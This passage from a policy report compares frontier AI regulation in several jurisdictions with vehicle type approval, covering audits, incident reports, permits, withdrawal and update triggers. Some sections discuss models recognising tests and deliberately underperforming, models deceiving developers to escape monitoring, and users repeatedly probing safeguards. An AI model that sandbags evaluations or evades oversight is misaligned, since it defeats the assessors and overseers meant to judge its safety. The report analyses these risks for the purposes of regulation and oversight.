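New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version has similar duties on frameworks and reports. The main differences are in supervision. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up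 to $3 million. The amendments removed the provision closest to a safety standard, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the emphasis on transparency partly to the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill with stronger liability provisions, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Illinois has since also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's report on the three states, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks. In November 2026, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

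The definitions in the state laws leave some gaps. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a "single incident". A model that helped criminals carry out a hundred separate attacks, each killing one person, might therefore fall outside the definition. The federal draft that FPF compared with these laws dropped that condition. It also let an event count as a critical safety incident before anyone was hurt, just as Waymo issued recalls for several faults before they had injured anyone. But the draft left out cases, included in the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

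### China's filing system

Of the regimes now in force, China's comes closest to prior approval. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and a company can't normally launch one until the filing goes through. Services used only inside a company are exempt.

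The company tests the service itself or hires someone else to do it. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the chatbot refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

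Chinese officials use the company's results but also put large batches of their own questions to the models, the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024).

These numerical pass marks make the Chinese system look more like a vehicle test than anything in Europe or California does, but they are suited to common failures. A chatbot can pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and the test would almost certainly miss a harm that appears once in a million conversations. The questions also concern what a chatbot writes, so a good score is little evidence about whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's control.

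After an important update, the company must arrange a new security assessment. Another company that builds an app on an already filed model normally goes through a simpler local registration. This resembles type approval, which covers every copy of a product, although the app may use the model in ways that the original filing didn't address.

### Three bills in Congress

No US federal statute requires permission to release a general-purpose model, but the government has become much more involved in practice. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI risks and asked for ways to report incidents. By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

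*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) includes that deadline in its comparison of the three main proposals in Congress. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues from both parties in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). That version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, but it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's November revision lets states exceed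 the federal rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards to measure them against. The bill thus combines something like AV STEP's outside assessors with a power to stop models, which AV STEP never had over ordinary vehicles.

Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** is the closest of the three to type approval, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification, as technical services do for cars. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If that is right, American developers currently need something like official permission, without a statute that sets out what evidence they must provide or the grounds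 for refusal.

**The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before the company's own staff could use them and before public release. That goes further than vehicle approval, because no authority tests a prototype before the manufacturer's engineers drive it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, argues that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

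The SAFE AI Act also deals most directly with change. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require a given level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Vehicle rules respond to changes one at a time and don't limit the pace of development.

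The effect of any licensing law will depend heavily on where it draws the line between a new model and an update. If the law treats too many changes as updates, a developer could release a much more capable system as a new version of an approved one. If it treats too few changes as updates, officials would have to approve routine corrections.

These proposals may change a good deal before Congress votes on any of them. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, roughly as long as the Dutch authority spent examining one version of Tesla's system, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

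### What developers publish about themselves

Much of the public evidence about the safety of general-purpose models comes from documents that developers began publishing voluntarily. With a major release, the leading companies usually publish a system card that describes the model's capabilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. As with NHTSA's voluntary safety self-assessments, each company chooses the format and decides what to leave out. But system cards tend to be much more informative because they report test results for a particular model.

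Companies also judge their models against thresholds they wrote themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework and therefore needed stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The finding went against the company's commercial interest, and later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported it. But another company could set the threshold at a different level.

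OpenAI has also started to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November it described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). The vehicle rules concentrate on sale and use on public roads. A general-purpose model can do damage before release, for example by breaking out of a test environment, so a review only at release would come too late for some of the risk.

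Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is perhaps the nearest published equivalent to a vehicle safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so.

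### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its reviews show that an outside assessor can accept a company's conclusion but reject the evidence for it.

In May 2026, METR reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

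In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They again tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

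This is a serious criticism, because an argument that depends on the models' limited abilities stops holding as they improve. A type-approval authority that reached the same view of a carmaker's file could withhold approval until the evidence improved. METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't do so or redact anything.

The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR saw far more for two further reviews in November but could publish less of it. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them.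 Readers are in much the same position as Europeans who want to know why the Dutch authority approved Tesla's system.

The other November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined whether the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to the review, they plausibly had, though the risk from them was low. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic made this decision itself, though outside scrutiny may have played some part.

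A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Even an official with full power to refuse approval would therefore have a harder job than a vehicle assessor, who can at least put a dummy on the track and see whether the car stops.

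### The regimes compared

| Regime | Evidence required | Who judges it | Can officials block release beforehand? | What a changed model triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Evaluations and risk assessment; a Model Report under the Code | The developer, usually with external evaluators; the AI Office can review | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | An updated Model Report if the safety argument no longer holds; regular updates for the most capable models |
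| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Technical documents and quality management | Mostly the provider; an outside body in some cases | Only where an outside body must certify | A new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes planned in advance |
| California, SB 53 | A published framework and transparency reports | The developer | No | A new report if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
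| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer, with oversight by a state office | No | Much the same as in California |
| China, public generative AI services | A security assessment with numerical pass marks | The provider or a tester it hires, then the Cyberspace Administration | Yes, in practice | Another security assessment after an important update |
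| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Depends on what counts as a new model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Evaluations to support an application for approval | Independent verification organisations and the regulator | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Depends on what counts as a new model |
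| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Tests against government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Tests before internal or public deployment; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Voluntary practice | System cards, risk reports and early safety cases | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | No, only the developer can | Whatever the developer's own policy requires |

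## Which parts of vehicle regulation could work for general-purpose AI?

Company audits, incident reports, version records and staged permits could all work for general-purpose AI models with moderate changes. Limits on where a system operates and comparisons with a careful human are also central to vehicle regulation, but they suit only some uses of a model. The power to withdraw a product works well while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but it hardly works once anyone can download the model.

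People who accept most of these measures still disagree about whether officials should have to approve a model before its release.

### A scheme modelled on aircraft certification

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how approval could work. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft and would apply it to any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

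The developer needs permission twice. Before training, it must describe the model, show that its data centres can resist theft, and predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. Each prediction has a tolerance range. If the model improves faster than predicted, the developer has to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The regulator can halt training in extreme cases, for example if the model matches the best existing ones a third of the way through.

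While the model is still being trained, the developer and the regulator agree on requirements for release and on experiments to test each one. The requirements are patterned on aircraft rules, one of which requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Aircraft with unusual features must also meet extra conditions (the Airbus A380 had 32). After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If the results are good enough, the regulator issues a document listing the conditions under which the model may be deployed, and any other deployment is illegal.

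Salvador argues mainly that developers know far more about their models than the government does, and that a company that needs approval has a reason to produce and share good evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this, since METR could criticise the evidence but had no power to demand more. Salvador also expects the workload to be manageable because few companies can afford to train very large models.

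The scheme's weak point is its list of requirements. The list must be complete enough that a model which meets every item is safe to release, and Salvador acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write such a list or test for everything on it.

### Why drug approval may be a poor guide

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) considered the other popular precedent, the approval of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a power of veto, and argue that it works for medicines because certain conditions hold. A molecule stays the same after approval. Researchers know many of the ways drugs cause harm, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they do. New medicines are also hard to develop and sell in secret, and one that fails its trials poses little danger while nobody is taking it.

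Frontier models, the most capable ones, meet few of these conditions. Further training or new tools can change a model's behaviour after approval. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on harms that have never happened, and testers tend to look for the harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model can also do harm before release if somebody steals it.

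Automated driving suggests that regulators can manage systems that change after approval. Authorities already do this for driving software, if imperfectly, by auditing the company and examining important changes. The difficulty of measuring risk is a more serious problem for general-purpose AI. Most failures of driving software show up as crashes or near-crashes, which can be counted.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and a power to remove products from sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Lighter rules for AI could likewise produce the knowledge that approval requires. They acknowledge that this gradual approach is risky because the first catastrophe could be hard to recover from.

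### Is AI a product at all?

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* objects to product regulation more broadly. Product rules typically compare the harm from a new product with the harm from whatever it replaces. Leicht thinks this comparison is fair for self-driving cars, but not for a technology that people hope will change the world. The abilities that make a model a good tutor can also make it useful to a criminal, and an official responsible for preventing one kind of harm has no way to weigh that harm against benefits elsewhere.

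Leicht adds that product rules do not address effects that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have harmed teenagers' mental health, a review of the first iPhone would not have prevented that harm. Product rules also tend not to cover models that a company uses only internally. Leicht would rather regulate AI developers and the control of data, computing power and models, accepting that some preventable harms will occur.

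This is a good argument against separate rules for every kind of harm. It is less persuasive against an approval limited to a few catastrophic risks, which would not affect most of the trade-offs. Salvador's scheme also starts before training, so it takes account of what happens inside the company. The audit of a manufacturer's safety management in vehicle law is close to the company regulation Leicht prefers.

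### Principles first, details later

Approval could rest on a broad principle, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure, or on detailed rules that prescribe particular tests. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage superficial compliance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles. Regulators would closely monitor how developers apply them, urgently build their own expertise, and probably add more detailed rules over time.

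The UN vehicle rules developed in the opposite direction, from an exact formula for cut-ins to a safety case. A general-purpose model is used in an even wider range of situations than a car, which supports starting with principles. However, applying principles requires skilled assessors immediately, and Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise. Some requirements, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, can be specific from the start.

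### The argument in 2026

Many 2026 proposals call for outside scrutiny but differ on who should provide it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, verify developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government a larger role. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) calls for a new federal agency. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants an approval system like the one for medicines, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

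The industry has moved towards supervising itself through a common body. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the administration might accept a similar body, and argued that its success would depend on how it was designed.

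Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is more sceptical and would generally use existing law to govern AI within each industry. Lorica finds it more practical to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, but asks who would set the criteria. Industry-specific law is well suited to an AI system that reads X-rays, but less suited to a model that could help someone attack hospitals, banks and power stations in the same week.

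The United States may already have a form of government approval for AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up testing of frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the order nevertheless built much of the structure a mandatory scheme would need. By late June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, was calling the order compulsory approval in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. If that reading is right, a statute would mainly add published criteria and a way to contest decisions.

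### An operating domain for something that can do almost anything

A lane keeping system will not switch on in a city, and an examiner can check this in an afternoon. The limit works because a motorway differs from a city street in ways that sensors and maps can detect.

A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. Users give it tasks its developer never considered, and a request often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse, a novelist or somebody planning an attack.

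Regulators could instead limit the circumstances of use. Salvador's deployment document does this. It could specify who may use the model, which tools the model may operate, how long it may work without supervision and which safeguards must be running. A bank's customer-service assistant that can look up a balance but can't run code or browse the internet comes fairly close to having an operational design domain. Such limits are enforceable as long as the model runs on servers that the developer or a known customer controls.

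Approval is harder when other companies build the model into their own products. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies can change the risk considerably, but often lack the expertise and confidential information to test for it. The approval would therefore have to state what they may change and make the developer responsible for testing the riskiest combinations.

Limits of this kind are weakest against deliberate misuse. UN Regulation No. 157 covers tampering and foreseeable misuse, but it mainly addresses inattentive drivers. Some of a model's users will keep trying to get past its safeguards until they succeed. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts to get help with a crime, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer can lower that chance by detecting repeated attempts and closing the account. An assessor should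 therefore test the safeguards and the monitoring together, by paying skilled people to try to defeat them.

### Which human should a model match?

The competent and careful driver is a useful benchmark because driving is one task and a crash is a clear failure. Similar benchmarks are possible for narrow uses of a model. For example, an authority could compare an AI tax assistant's answers with those of qualified advisers.

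Even then, a model that is as accurate as a human adviser can pose a greater risk because it serves more people. An adviser who gives bad advice to one client in 1,000 and has 500 clients will probably harm nobody or one person. A model with the same error rate and ten million users would harm 10,000, and many of them might receive the same wrong answer in the same week.

Comparing a model with a careful human makes little sense for the most dangerous abilities. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may be no more dangerous than a leading virologist, but the public can use the model for a few dollars a month. The test should be how much the model adds to what people could already do. Researchers can study this by giving similar tasks to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

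The result depends on which ordinary tools the second group can use. If they include models already on the market, each new release will seem to add little, even if ten releases together have made an attack much easier. To avoid this, a regulator would have to fix the baseline at a particular date or set an absolute limit.

### Tests that the developer can't predict

The unpredictable track tests of Regulation No. 157 could have a good equivalent for AI. Salvador suggests that regulators build a private collection of experiments and not tell the developer which of its own experiments they will repeat. Secrecy is even more useful in testing AI than on a test track, because published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data.

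The authority also must be independent enough to report unwelcome results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Sunstein would prefer a commission with several members and protection from political pressure, but doubts that Congress still has the constitutional power to create one.

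Surprise tests don't solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Even a secret test can look artificial if it involves, for example, an invented company, a conveniently available password and no other staff. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell described this problem mainly as a concern about training. Since then, developers have reported models that remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Anthropic's August risk report lists this among its limitations.

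Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 real sessions. If it behaves the same way in tests, then by the 3/n rule assessors need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the rate in testing falls to one in 10,000 and assessors need about 30,000 runs, and if it detects every test, they won't see the behaviour however many runs they do.

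A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which would distort tests of ability as well as tests of conduct. Assessors can partly address this by building tests from records of real work, with private details removed, or by training a copy of the model to perform as well as it can on the task. They can also look for signs in the model's internal activity that it has identified a test, and check whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signs. None of these methods is reliable enough to support an approval by itself. Monitoring a sample of real use is the closest equivalent to a road test, but it happens after some exposure to the risk.

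### Auditing the company

Process audits need the least adaptation because they examine an organisation rather than its product. An auditor can find out who may overrule the safety team, whether staff repeated the tests after weakening a safeguard, and how many people could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). These questions also apply to models the company never releases.

Vehicle auditors can rely on established standards and long experience with suppliers, documents and factories. AI safety practices are much newer, and Schuett and colleagues expect developers to invent many of the good ones. An auditor would therefore first check whether a company follows its own written procedures and can justify them.

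Audits also need many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer AI companies to supervise, but there is no comparable body of trained staff to do it.

Companies and auditors disagree about how much of an audit should be published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is legitimate because a full account of a model's weaknesses could help competitors and attackers. A law could require auditors to give the authority all their findings. The company could propose cuts only to the public version, and the authority would decide whether to accept them, so the company could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

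### Permits in stages

California's three permit stages each limit how many people a fault can hurt and produce evidence for the next.

For a frontier model, the first stage has to come well before public release, because employees may use the model to write code or run experiments before then, and thieves could copy it. Salvador therefore puts one of the two main decisions before training. A workable sequence might be permission to train, then contained testing, limited use by staff, use by selected customers, and finally general release.

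In California, a safety driver can brake when the software makes a mistake. Similarly, staff can approve each important action of an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. But an agent may take thousands of steps an hour, and a person approving all of them will soon stop reading them. The practical substitute is automatic monitoring that blocks risky actions and sends a small number to a human for review.

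Evidence from early stages is also less representative than test miles on public roads. Use by selected customers can show whether a model makes serious mistakes at work, but it shows almost nothing about how criminals would use the model. Adversarial testers have to supply that evidence before general release. Requiring a fixed number of sessions would have the same weakness as California's 50,000-mile requirement.

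### Reporting incidents

A car crash happens at a known place and leaves visible damage, and the police or an insurer often hear of it. Harm from an AI model can be much harder to trace. A fraudster who uses a model to write messages won't report it, and the victim may not know a model wrote them. The developer may have a log of the conversation but not know what happened afterward.

Reports should therefore cover near misses as well as harm, as Salvador proposes. Near misses could include a method that defeats a safeguard, an agent that gains access it was not given, or an attempt to steal a model's weights. The EU's Code of Practice already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so much of the remaining work is to define near misses.

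Like the American crash reports, these reports would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used. Developers could also report the number of sessions or hours of agent work, broken down by type of task and level of access.

Regulators would have to check that companies file their reports. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Regulators could make permit renewal depend on complete reports, which would give companies a stronger reason to file them.

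### Withdrawing a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a carmaker can recall a car, because it can switch off public access within minutes and no owner has to install anything. The administration's action against Fable shows that a government can also get a hosted model withdrawn.

Suddenly withdrawing a model can cause harm if hospitals or companies depend on it, or if an agent is halfway through moving money between accounts. An automated lane keeping system has a planned way to stop when its driver doesn't respond. A developer could similarly keep an older approved version ready and design agents to leave their work in a safe state.

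Withdrawing a model mostly stops working once its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. People can then copy the file, change it and run it on their own machines without monitoring. A court can order well-known websites to remove the file, but it can't find every copy.

Authorities would therefore have to put more effort into the decision before publication. They should assume that somebody will remove the model's safeguards, and test a copy from which experts have already removed them. A developer could also first offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. This would delay the benefits of open weights, which let researchers study a model closely and let customers avoid depending on a few companies. For a model without dangerous abilities, those benefits may well outweigh the loss of control.

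### Recording which version is running

A hash of a model's weights identifies its exact version, so it could easily serve as the equivalent of a car's software identification number. The authority could compare the hash of the model it tested with that of the model on the company's servers. Salvador regards companies substituting a different model as a serious enforcement problem, so the authority would need to inspect the servers rather than rely only on a declaration.

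The record should cover the model's standing instructions, tools, safety filters and permitted working time as well as its weights, because all of these affect what it can do. Another company that adds its own tools should keep a record of them. Investigators could then reconstruct the system involved in an incident.

One identification number can cover slightly different software in two cars, so AI developers should record both the approval number and the exact version. This matters for incident data because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, officials can combine reports about several systems only if they know how similar the systems are.

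### The same name, a different system

Suppose an authority approves a model called Atlas for conversation and short programming tasks. Atlas has no internet access and may work on a task for up to ten minutes. In the authority's tests, Atlas breaks into a simulated company network in 2% of attempts. The approval requires a new review if that rate reaches 10%.

Three months later, the developer trains Atlas further on long programming tasks, using 1% as much computing power as the original training. It adds a web browser and a tool for running code, and raises the maximum working time to 12 hours, 72 times as long as before. The product is still called Atlas. Suppose the success rates in the network test are as follows:

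| Change to Atlas | Success rate | Review if extra training exceeds a third of the original? | Review if success reaches 10%? | Review if permitted use changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 5% | No | No | No |
| New tools only | 7% | No | No | Yes |
| Longer working time only | 3% | No | No | Yes |
| All three together | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |

The trigger based on computing power misses added tools and longer working time, which require no training. It also misses the further training, which is far too small to reach the one-third threshold taken from the EU guidelines on companies that modify someone else's model. Computing power is more useful for deciding which new models should enter the scheme, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Even then, a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Salvador notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters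 was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

A trigger based on **measured capability** tracks the actual danger most closely and catches the combined change. But the developer has to test the complete new system. If separate teams each test only their own change, all three can report that Atlas is below 10%. The trigger also works only if the developer measures the right abilities and the model performs as well as it can on the test.

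The trigger based on **permitted use** resembles California's list of changes that need an amended permit. It is easy to enforce, and the new tools and the longer working time set it off before anyone runs a test. The further training does not set it off, just as California's list would not cover a new perception network.

A sensible rule would require a review whenever a developer expands a system's tools, access or working time, or retrains it in a way that moves a listed ability past its limit. The developer should compare each version with the one the authority approved, so that a series of small changes doesn't go unnoticed. It should also repeat the tests at regular intervals even when nothing has changed, because users discover better ways to get results from the same model.

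Salvador would usually let a model stay in use while the regulator checks a modification made for safety reasons. That is reasonable for an update that fixes a security flaw, but the new Atlas should keep its old tools and time limit until the review is complete.

### Approving future changes in advance

Reviewing every important change separately could overwhelm an authority. The FDA's partial answer for medical devices is the "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI.

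When a manufacturer applies to the FDA to sell, for example, software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, it can submit a plan for the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner. The plan describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update, and what results the software must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the agreed method. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn.

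A model developer could use such a plan for narrow changes. The plan might allow retraining to block a newly discovered way around the safeguards if the developer reruns all the agreed tests, adds no tools and keeps the network test result below 4%. The developer could release such a fix the same day. The further training of Atlas would not qualify because its network test result was 5%, and the new tools and longer working time would also fall outside the plan.

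The FDA's approach depends on features that general-purpose models mostly lack. The stroke software keeps the same intended use, and doctors can usually establish which patients had a stroke. Retraining a general-purpose model to write better code may change how it answers medical questions or how readily it deceives a user. An agreed set of tests covers only some of these side effects. A developer that uses the same tests for dozens of updates may also select versions that happen to do well on them, so the authority would need to replace some of the tests regularly.

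An authority also cannot use a plan to approve abilities that nobody foresaw. Salvador's forecasts with tolerance ranges could help, because a result outside the range would be a reason to stop. If a developer predicts a success rate between 3% and 6% and gets 15%, the authority learns that the developer does not understand the change well enough to make it without review.

### Eighteen months is a long time

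The Dutch authority examined Tesla's driver assistance system for more than 18 months. Salvador's scheme assumed that each developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, so a long review might have been barely tolerable. The pace has since increased. OpenAI was restricting access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and assessing the more capable Astra in September.

If a developer finished a new model every three months and each review took 18 months, the authority would have six of that developer's models under review at once. The public would always be using models at least 18 months old, while the developer's own staff could be using the newest. Test results would also become outdated during the review as people found better tools and techniques. Customers might turn to foreign models outside the scheme, although Carpenter and Ezell point out that competition between countries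 doesn't always favour lax rules. European drug regulation eventually moved towards the stricter American approach.

Suppose that one model in 100 would cause a disaster if released and that reviewers catch half of these. They would have to review 200 models, on average, to prevent one disaster. If each review took 18 months, the delays would postpone a total of 300 years' worth of one model's benefits, compared with about 17 years' worth if each took one month. These benefits include only what a new model adds to the ones people can already use, which may be modest for many tasks but large for medical research or defence against cyberattacks.

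Preventing a pandemic that killed millions of people would easily justify the longer delay, but preventing an ordinary product fault would not. The calculation is therefore very sensitive to the probability and size of the disaster, which Carpenter and Ezell say nobody can estimate well. It does show that making a review faster without lowering its detection rate is very valuable, and that a review that catches almost nothing is hardly worth even a short delay.

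Some of the approval work can happen during development. Salvador proposes that the regulator and developer plan the tests during the months of training, leaving only the final experiments and the decision for afterwards. The law could also set a deadline. In 1938, American drug law gave officials 60 days to reject a new medicine, and in 1962 it extended this to 180 days. A short deadline protects companies if the regulator fails to act, but if a model is approved automatically when time runs out, a developer has less reason to answer difficult questions promptly. The law could pause the deadline while the regulator waits for missing evidence.

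The length of the review should also depend on how easily the authority can correct a mistake. If it wrongly approves a hosted model and somebody notices the problem, it can restrict the model the next day. A model whose developer plans to publish the weights should get a longer review, because the authority cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.
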